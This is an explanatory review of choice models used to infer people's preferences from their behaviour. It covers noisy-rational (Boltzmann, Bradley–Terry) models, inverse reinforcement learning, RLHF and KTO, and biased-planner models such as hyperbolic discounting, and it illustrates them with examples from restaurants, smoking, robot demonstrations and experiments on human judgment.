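# Models of human choice for inferring preferences from behaviour: noisy rationality and cue-based accounts

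## What it takes to infer a preference from a choice

Economists, psychologists and builders of AI systems often want to know what people value, and much of their evidence comes from what people choose. To infer a preference from a choice, an observer needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice given a person's preferences and situation. Most methods use a model in which people maximise some measure of value but make random errors. In a second group of models, people judge value from the evidence around them, so the wording of an offer or a pre-ticked option on a form can change a choice by changing a belief. Observers who use different models can infer different preferences from the same behaviour.

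Suppose every main course at a restaurant comes with salad, but customers can ask for fries instead. A diner orders without mentioning the side dish and gets the salad. She may like salad more than fries, she may have taken the salad as the restaurant's recommendation and followed it, or she may not have cared enough to speak up. Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012), in *The default pull*, give a longer list of reasons for keeping a default: loss aversion (giving up the salad feels worse than gaining the fries feels good), inattention, the cost of switching, and information conveyed by the default. They warn that one often cannot tell these reasons apart.

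Sales figures suggest that the ambiguity matters in practice. In 2012 the Silver Diner chain changed its children's menu, and a study compared about 350,000 meals ordered before and after. According to HuffPost's *When the Default Isn't Fries and Soda* (2015), 57% of children's orders included fries when fries were the default side, and 22% did when they were not. The new menu also had more meals that met nutrition standards, so the default may not account for the whole gap. Still, an analyst who saw only the old receipts would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether most families wanted fries from one who saw only the new receipts. Many customers do reject a default. *Progress Evaluation for the Restaurant Industry* cites sales data for Walt Disney's children's meals from 2010 to 2012, in which 48% of customers kept the healthy default side dish and 66% kept the healthy default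 drink.

People seem to allow for this when they judge others. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, showed 120 American adults illustrated stories about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate at school. A star marked the snack that the parents had picked. The adults then rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more). Children who took broccoli got an average rating of 1.43 when the parents had picked chocolate and 2.05 when the parents had picked broccoli, so the adults inferred a weaker liking for broccoli when it was the parents' pick. For children who took chocolate, the parents' pick made almost no difference. The average was 3.87 when the parents had picked chocolate and 3.84 when they had picked broccoli.

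Liu and colleagues suggest that a recommendation accounts for eating broccoli, so the observer has less reason to think the child likes it, whereas few children need a recommendation to eat chocolate. The chocolate ratings were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a difference, but a repeat with a scale from −100 to 100 gave the same pattern. The design is better evidence about deference than about inertia, since every child in the stories had to pick a bowl and none could get a snack by doing nothing. When children aged seven and eight judged the same choices, they reversed the adults' pattern, distinguishing between the two chocolate-eaters but not between the two broccoli-eaters. Perhaps children do not see a parent's advice as much of a reason to eat broccoli. If so, the two age groups inferred different preferences from the same choices because they had different ideas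 of how preferences and advice produce choices.

### Bayes' rule for preferences

There is an exact form for what the adults did by intuition. Call the person whose preferences are in question the chooser. Bayes' rule for the problem is then

P(preferences | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences) × P(preferences)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the observer considers each possible set of preferences before seeing any choices. The term on the left is the posterior, which is how probable the observer considers each set after seeing the choices. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every possible set of preferences and rescales the results to add up to one. The middle term, P(choices | preferences), is the choice model.

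With only two hypotheses the rule is easier to read as odds:

P(prefers salad | took salad) / P(prefers fries | took salad) = [P(took salad | prefers salad) / P(took salad | prefers fries)] × [P(prefers salad) / P(prefers fries)]

The first ratio on the right contains everything the observer learns from the meal. If people who prefer fries nearly always ask for them, that ratio is large, and the salad is good evidence of a preference for salad. If nobody at this restaurant ever changes the side dish, both probabilities are one, so the ratio is one and the observer's opinion doesn't change, no matter how many such meals she sees.

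Even the simple inference that the diner prefers the salad because she took it relies on a choice model. That model is strict, since it assumes that people take what they prefer with probability one.

Deference complicates the inference. A diner who trusts the kitchen may want the salad tonight because of what she believes about it, and would want fries if she believed something else. So the hypotheses have to cover beliefs as well as tastes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies Bayes' rule to hypotheses of this kind. Each one specifies what a person values, what they believe about the world, how they plan, and how much random error their actions contain. The paper infers all four together from one sequence of actions.

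### Learning a reward from behaviour

Machine learning researchers usually call the quantity to be inferred a reward, and economists call it utility. It is a number for each option or outcome that represents how much the chooser values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm learns by trial and error which behaviour gets the most reward. This works well for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody has a comparable formula for how well a table has been cleaned.

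Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour as given and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they noted that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Economists had been studying much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have arrived at closely related mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of a health economist who wants to infer from treatment decisions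 how physicians weigh risks against benefits.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing two outputs of an AI system and saying which is better. A statistical procedure then fits a reward under which the preferred outputs tend to score higher, and developers train the system to produce high-scoring outputs. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asks two language models who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a current source, and the person prefers that answer. The comparison doesn't show whether the name or the caution decided it. Comparisons also reveal only differences in reward, because adding ten to the score of every answer leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

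Both methods apply Bayes' rule or something close to it, so both need a choice model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of aligning AI with human values, and lists the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour among that approach's known problems.

### Frames, defaults and menus

The diner's choice depended on its context, meaning the frame, default, menu or procedure in which a person chooses. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by the way the options are described. Shoppers think more highly of ground beef labelled "75% lean" than of the same beef labelled "25% fat". A default effect is a change caused by which option applies if the chooser does nothing, as with the fries at the Silver Diner. A menu effect is a change caused by what else is on offer. The blog post *Are We Rational?*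 describes a man who prefers steak to salmon until he hears that the restaurant also serves lobster, and then orders the salmon.

Effects like these can violate four conditions that theorists ordinarily impose on consistent preferences.

- Description invariance: logically equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. The beef labels violate it.
- Procedure invariance: different ways of asking for a person's preferences give the same ranking. A form on which one ticks a box to get the salad and a form on which one ticks a box to refuse it should produce the same number of salads, and with a default effect they do not.
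- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Menus can upset this condition too, since each pair of options is a small menu of its own. A diner might take salmon over steak, steak over pasta, and pasta over salmon.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third option does not change the relative standing of the first two. The lobster violates it.

The fourth condition has a counterpart for market shares. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* explains that marketing researchers long used a standard model in which a new brand takes customers from existing brands in proportion to their shares. If two brands hold 60% and 40% of a market and a new brand takes a tenth of it, the model predicts that their shares will fall to 54% and 36%, keeping the ratio between them at three to two.

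A chooser who has one fixed ranking of the options and always takes the highest satisfies all four conditions, so a violation shows that the chooser did not choose this way. The chooser may have made a mistake, the ranking may have changed with the context, or the chooser may have learned something from the menu. The man in the restaurant might love salmon but only trust it when it is fresh, and a kitchen that stocks lobster is probably careful about its seafood. Some theorists would say that he has violated none of the conditions, because they intend the conditions on menus only for changes that don't affect the chooser's information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* record this defence but add that it is unclear how to tell when the conditions apply without relying on criteria of the same kind. That seems a serious problem for an observer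 who sees only the choices.

### Predicting a choice and recovering a preference

An observer could try to avoid these difficulties by predicting what people will do without inferring their preferences. In imitation learning, engineers fit a rule that maps situations to actions, and they need not assume that the actions are good. Rawat and Rust compare this to the branch of econometrics that summarises behaviour without a theory of what people want. Such a rule can work well while circumstances stay the same.

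A summary of past choices is not enough to predict behaviour in new circumstances or to judge who would be better off. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. Rawat and Rust report that, in these simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions from cars. No summary of past purchases could support the claim about welfare. But that claim assumes that car buyers maximise expected utility, and if their purchases contain systematic mistakes, the estimated preferences contain them too.

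A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still infer the wrong preferences. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that predicts a cigarette tomorrow will be right nearly every day, but if it also treats choices as roughly optimal, it will assign smoking a higher reward than abstaining, which may well be wrong. A model that includes a strong wish to quit and a stronger momentary temptation could predict the same daily cigarettes and lead to the opposite advice. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, estimates from a national survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022, that 67.7% of them wanted to quit and that about half had tried in the past year, while only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Some respondents may have said they wanted to quit because it sounded respectable, but attempts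 to quit are behaviour too, and an observer who counts only cigarettes misses them.

Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that more data of the same sort will not close the gap between choice and preference. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he manages by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry's algorithm orders large bags, and then more of them. Its predictions of what he will eat are excellent, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. Kleinberg et al. compare inferring preferences to using sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring preferences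 from behaviour similarly requires a model of how preferences lead to choices.

### Two families of choice model

Models of choice fall into two broad families. Noisy-rational models assume that people try to choose the best option but make random errors, so they take better options more often than worse ones. Later versions explicitly model specific departures from rationality, such as false beliefs or an excessive pull towards immediate rewards. Cue-based models assume that people often do not know how good an option is and estimate it from cues, which are observable features of a situation that they use as evidence about value. Frames, defaults and menus can all be cues. *Biases and Implicit Knowledge* (Cunningham, 2013) adds that fast, automatic judgments can draw on information that the conscious mind does not have. *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making* (Cunningham,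 2015) models one part of the mind as passing its conclusion to another without all the evidence for it, which produces framing effects. A noisy-rational model would explain the diner's salad by its reward, random error and perhaps a slight reluctance to speak to the waiter. A cue-based model would allow that the default changed how good she expected the salad to be.

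## Choice as noisy maximisation

A diner who prefers salad will sometimes order fries. If people took what they prefer with probability one, a single plate of fries would prove that she did not prefer salad, and an observer who saw her order each side dish once could only conclude that she was indifferent. Noisy-rational models avoid this by giving every option some probability, and better options a higher one. The usual version is

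P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

where r(a) is the reward of option a, the sum runs over every option b on offer, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely choices track reward. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches one. Researchers in robotics call this Boltzmann rationality, because Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form. Economists know it as the multinomial logit and programmers as the softmax.

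With two options the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who wrote about paired comparisons in 1952. If the salad is worth one unit more than the fries, the diner takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The parameter also determines how much an observer learns from each meal. Suppose the observer has two hypotheses, that the salad is worth one unit more and that the fries are. One order of salad multiplies the odds in favour of the salad hypothesis by 2.7 if β is 1, and by 20 if β is 3.

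*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains a language model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward, but it still relies on Bradley–Terry's assumption about how rewards produce comparisons.

### Three routes to the same formula

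In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive desirability v(a) and that people choose it with probability v(a) / Σ v(b). Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, show that setting v(a) equal to exp(r(a)) gives the Boltzmann formula. If adding the same amount to every reward is to leave choices unchanged, each extra unit of reward must multiply desirability by a constant factor, as the exponential function does.

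Economists start from a chooser who makes no mistakes. In the version that Rawat and Rust present, her full utility for an option is r(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that she knows about and the observer does not. For example, the diner may have had potatoes for lunch. She always takes the option with the highest total, but her choices look random to anyone who cannot see the shocks. If the shocks are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities), her choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. In that formula, β is one divided by the scale of the shocks, so bigger shocks mean a smaller β. Normally distributed shocks would be at least as plausible, but they give no simple formula, so researchers have to approximate the probabilities by computer.

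A third derivation assumes that the observer knows only the options and the average reward the chooser obtains. Many sets of probabilities would produce that average. Under the maximum-entropy principle, she adopts the most even one, because anything less even would assume something she has no evidence for. Entropy, −Σ P(a) log P(a), measures how even the probabilities are. Maximising it while holding the average reward fixed gives log P(a) = β r(a) + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula again. Here β is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, the rate at which entropy must fall as the average reward rises.

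These derivations make the same predictions but explain the noise differently. With Gumbel shocks, the salad-lover who orders fries wants fries tonight. Other researchers read the same formula as a description of errors, so she wants salad and has ordered fries by mistake. A waiter who knew her rewards should accept the order in the first case and query it in the second, but he could not work out which case applied from any number of her orders. Much of the machine-learning literature assumes a direct taste for randomising, though Rawat and Rust remark that it is unclear why a person would have one. They point to a possible explanation from Matějka and McKay (2015). If learning about the options takes effort, and entropy measures that effort, then someone who gathers the optimal amount of information will also choose according to a softmax.

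### Sequences of actions

A driver who turns left at a junction cares less about the turn than about where it leads. To handle this, the model replaces the reward of an action with its long-run value. Write s for the current state (the junction), r(s,a) for the immediate reward of action a, V(s′) for the value of reaching the next state s′, and γ for a discount factor between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. The value of taking a in state s is then

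Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

For a perfect maximiser, V(s) is simply the largest Q(s,a) available, a rule that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. The noisy version replaces the maximum with a smoothed maximum:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a))

These two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The driver takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s,a)), and as β grows, the smoothed maximum approaches the ordinary maximum.

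With this smoothing, a junction with two routes each worth 10 is itself worth 10.69 when β is 1. On the economists' reading, the extra 0.69 is a real benefit, because a driver with two routes can take whichever suits her that morning. If the noise is error, a second route of the same value should add nothing. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, treated the noise as error. They calculated values with the ordinary maximum, then applied the softmax to the resulting choices.

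John Rust derived the soft Bellman equation from Gumbel shocks in the 1980s, extending Daniel McFadden's work on single choices. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same equation from maximum entropy in 2010, while working on how machines could learn from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust show that the two models and their estimates are almost the same. A typical algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as motorway miles and left turns. It guesses the weights, solves the soft Bellman equation, and calculates how many motorway miles and left turns a driver with those weights would accumulate. If real drivers accumulate more motorway miles, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops when the totals match, which is also when the weights make the observed trips most probable. Ziebart's group tried an early version on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and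 correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in trips not used for fitting.

### Near-duplicate options

Dividing the probability of one option by that of another gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β [r(A) − r(B)])

and no other option appears on the right-hand side. So the Boltzmann model has independence of irrelevant alternatives built in. With rewards that stay fixed, hearing about the lobster cannot turn a preference for steak into a preference for salmon.

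The condition causes problems even when people's preferences are ordinary. Bobu and colleagues imagine two equally good paths to a goal, one passing to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two near-copies of the right-hand path are added, all four paths are equally good, so each gets 0.25. The predicted chance of going left has halved only because there are more versions of the path on the right. Such clusters of similar paths are normal in robotics, because a robot's possible movements form a continuum in which nearly every path has close neighbours and some have many more than others.

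Their correction, which they call LESS, divides the exponentiated reward of each path by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) ∝ exp(r(path)) / Σ similarity(path, other path)

The sum runs over all the available paths, including the path itself. Similarity is highest when two paths have identical features and falls as their features diverge. Three nearly identical paths on the right therefore together have roughly the probability that one of them would have had alone.

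To test this, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and dropped three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw one good path on the left and three on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the gap between 23% and 41% is about six or seven people. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

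Crowding affects inference too. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many close alternatives, and too much from one with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more stable inferences from a single demonstration than the Boltzmann model did when the computer compared the demonstration with a small sample of alternative paths. But when they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann inferences were more stable. Stability is also a weaker test than accuracy, which they could not measure on the arm because nobody knew the true rewards.

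LESS needs a list of the features by which people judge similarity, and it corrects only one kind of menu effect. Lobster resembles salmon more than it resembles steak, so under LESS, adding lobster to the menu would lower salmon's share relative to steak. But adding lobster shifted the man in the restaurant toward salmon.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

People convey what they want in many ways besides choosing from a menu. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating all of them as Boltzmann choices. For each kind of feedback, the observer specifies a set of things the person could have done and a rule that maps each of them to robot behaviour. Someone who demonstrates a path has chosen it from all possible paths, and someone who compares two options has chosen one of the two. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen that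 push from all possible pushes, including none, and the rule maps each push to the path the arm would then follow. Someone who hits the emergency stop has chosen a moment, which the rule maps to the path up to that moment. The same formula then applies to every kind of feedback, and an observer can combine a demonstration with several comparisons by multiplying their probabilities.

The scheme depends on guessing the set of options correctly. A person who demonstrates one path probably hasn't considered every other. Sets of paths also contain many of the near-duplicates that cause trouble for the Boltzmann model.

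The model also needs a value for β, but β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product, so choices reveal only that product. If a diner takes the salad 95% of the time, the salad could be worth one unit more than the alternative with β at 3, or three units more with β at 1. An observer therefore cannot distinguish a mild preference that someone acts on carefully from a strong one that they act on carelessly. For this reason, many researchers set β to 1 and let the size of the rewards account for both strength of preference and care. This is harmless when all the data come from one person doing one kind of task, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best, but it matters when an observer combines comparisons, which are easy to make, with demonstrations on an awkward joystick.

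Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated a separate β for each type of feedback. To separate the effect of β from that of the reward, they use a calibration phase in which the person gives feedback as if pursuing a reward the researchers have chosen. With the reward known, they choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. In simulations on small grids, where the simulated person chose by the Boltzmann formula, the fitted β did much better than a default of 1 when the person was very noisy, and nearly as well as the true value.

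Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth two units less than the alternative. Under the true rewards, that mistake has a probability of 12% at β = 1 but only 0.25% at β = 3, so an observer who wrongly assumes β = 3 will come close to rejecting the true rewards after seeing it once. Underestimating β is safer. If a person always picks the best option, the true rewards remain among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low estimate only makes the observer slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

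They also found that the most useful kind of feedback depends on β. A demonstration is a choice from a huge set, so it contains a lot of information if the person is careful. But a careless demonstrator may well choose one of the many paths that reveal little about the reward, whereas a researcher can construct a comparison in which either answer is informative. In the simulations, which used the same β for both kinds of feedback, demonstrations were more informative when β was high and comparisons were more informative when it was low.

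Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method with seven people on a grid, using slippery controls to make demonstrations deliberately hard. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The test was small, and the method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal about as carefully as their own. Fitting β also partly compensated for some simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, but did not help with excessive optimism.

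### Summed reward or regret

To model how people choose between two clips of behaviour, a researcher has to decide which quantity people noisily maximise. Researchers usually assume it is the sum of the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this assumption seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because only the second contains any damage, yet most viewers would presumably prefer the driving in the second.

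Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. Using V and Q for the values under the best possible behaviour,

regret(clip) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)]

where the sum runs over the steps in the clip. The chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is the Bradley–Terry formula with regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1) in place of the difference in reward. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. The driver who steers out of danger does well by this measure, and so does someone who declines a bad lottery ticket that would have won.

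Regret also has a theoretical advantage. If a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, it does best by reaching the goal quickly. If two points are added to the reward for each step, the robot gains one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. When the clips being compared are of equal length, this change raises both sums by the same amount, so the predicted comparisons stay the same. An observer who assumes that people compare summed reward therefore could not distinguish the two tasks, even with unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare regret, unlimited comparisons will lead to a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, whether or not the answers are noisy.

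To test the models on real people, they taught online participants a game in which a delivery van earns money by reaching its destination and loses money by hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to people's actual answers. Guessing at random scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the actual answers. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The difference between them mattered more in practice than it might appear from these scores, because with small samples the rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large samples, both models led to near-optimal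 driving.

The regret model requires people to recognise good actions, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out, and the regret model still performed better. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Comparisons between two complete answers to the same question appear to meet these conditions, so the choice between the models may matter more for robots than for chatbots.

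### Why researchers keep using it

Much of the model's appeal is practical. The choice probabilities have an exact formula, and the model has only one parameter besides the rewards. In the maximum-entropy version, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global one. Because every choice has a nonzero probability, a single mistaken choice never rules out the person's true preferences.

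Inverse reinforcement learning also works at a very large scale. The reward function behind the improved Google Maps routes had 360 million parameters, according to Rawat and Rust. This is good evidence that the method can find rewards useful for recommending routes, but weaker evidence about what drivers value, because a reward function can reflect drivers' habits and mistakes and still predict their routes well.

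The way people interpret each other's choices offers another kind of support. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 43 students to rank 47 choices between bags of candy, each shown on a card, by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked one particular candy, X. Taking X alone over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence, while taking a bag with X and three others over a single candy is very weak evidence, since most people would do so whatever they thought of X. The formula captures this difference. If every candy were worth one unit, then at β = 1 a person would take the single candy over the bag of four only 5% of the time, so anyone who does so probably likes that candy a lot.

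Jern and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula and ranked the 47 choices by the strength of the preference each implied. The correlation between the model's ranking and the students' average ranking was 0.98. Another 42 students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks instead of bags of candy, and the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model judged the tolerance for X on its own or relative to the other shocks. Two simpler rules did worse on the candy choices. Ranking them by how surprising each was overall gave a correlation of 0.74. Ranking them by how probable each would be if X were the favourite gave −0.51, partly because that rule gives the highest rank to choices with only one bag available.

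These results concern how people interpret choices, and people could share a mistaken theory of how choices are made. The cards also gave no context beyond the contents of the bags, with no default bag and no flattering labels. Still, the same pattern appears early in life. *The Child as Econometrician* uses a utility-maximising model from economics to explain results from three earlier papers on how children work out what others like, and *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children understand by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Adults also seem to allow for noise, since participants in another of Jern and colleagues' experiments did not expect other people to maximise utility perfectly.

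## Rational choice with specific biases added

The noisy-rational model treats mistakes as random, so they should roughly cancel out over many choices, but many human mistakes don't. A daily smoker who wants to quit errs in the same direction each time, and an observer who uses the model and watches for another year will only become more confident that the smoker prefers to smoke.

To add a specific bias, researchers separate the reward from the planner, the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour, errors included. They change one part of a rational planner to match a known human bias, then use Bayes' rule to infer the reward and the strength of the bias together. They usually keep some random error as well, so the model reduces to the noisy-rational model when the strength of the bias is zero.

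### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues added impatience and false beliefs to a model of rational choice. With a constant discount factor, a planner's preference between two dated rewards never changes as the dates approach. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

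Her behaviour also depends on whether she sees this coming. A naive planner assumes that she will weigh her options later as she weighs them now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that she will give in. For both, the value of action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, is

EU(s,a,d) = r(s,a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′,a′,d+1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she expects to take there. The naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d+1, which is how the options look from a distance. The sophisticated planner predicts it using a delay of zero, which is how they will look when she arrives. When the moment comes to act, both use a delay of zero and choose by the Boltzmann formula.

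The paper's examples take place on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 10. The nearer doughnut shop is seven steps away, the other is eight, and the café is ten steps away along a street that passes the second doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, values these options at 0.75, 0.67 and 0.91, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 3.3, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that if she took Alice's route she would stop for a doughnut, so she compares the nearer doughnut shop, at 0.75, with a twelve-step detour to the café that avoids temptation, at 0.77, and takes the detour.

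An observer has to infer Alice's preferences from her route. The route makes little sense whatever she prefers, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. Either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the shop without stopping.

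Allowing for false beliefs adds further explanations of a person's behaviour. The model represents her beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the world, and she updates these probabilities as she sees more. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have gone that way for noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. This explanation requires that she likes noodles and thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

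In another example, the same person makes three trips. She eats doughnuts on two of them and takes the detour to the café on the other. The model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and can explain the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these answers with human judgments, because the diners were imaginary and had no true preferences to check against. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the diner knew the area and were shown earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In a second experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. For each route, the three explanations that scored highest among people also scored highest in the model, and explanations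 based on false beliefs or plain preferences scored higher than those based on temptation.

A third group of 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them inferred that the diner preferred the café. The reported margin of error is seven points either way, so the result does not establish that most people would infer this. But if people had simply counted meals, nearly all of them would have said the diner preferred doughnuts. As in the candy experiments of Jern and colleagues, these people could share a mistaken theory of choice.

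### Gains, losses and language models

Hyperbolic discounting changes how the planner treats time. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, changes how it treats risky outcomes. People in this theory judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, such as what they have now:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

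In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. An α below one means that each extra dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. A λ above one means that losses matter more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. With these numbers, winning $100 is worth about 58 and losing $100 about −129, so a person would refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss unless the prize was at least about $250. The theory also uses a weighting function to replace true probabilities with perceived ones. People typically give too much weight to extreme outcomes, so they might treat a 20% chance of the top prize as though it were 30%.

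Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used part of this theory to train language models. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It needs only a label saying whether each answer is desirable or undesirable, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs comparisons. The "outcome" of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x,y) = log [probability of y under the model in training / probability of y under a reference model]

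where the reference model is normally the version from before this training. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model would now produce, which KTO estimates roughly. The value of an answer is then

v = λ_D σ(b[r − z₀]) if it is desirable, and v = λ_U σ(b[z₀ − r]) if it is undesirable

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic curve, b sets how sharply the curve bends, and λ_D and λ_U are weights. Training raises the average value, which makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less so.

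KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and its S-shaped curve, which flattens for large gains and losses. It replaces the original power function with the logistic curve because the exponent made training unstable. It drops the probability weighting function on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution of answers. Loss aversion is optional, and the weights for desirable and undesirable answers are both 1 by default. These weights depend on how an answer is labelled, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's λ applies to any outcome below the reference point.

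KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Removing the reference point lowered the KTO score on that test by 4 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one more like DPO's lowered it by 11.

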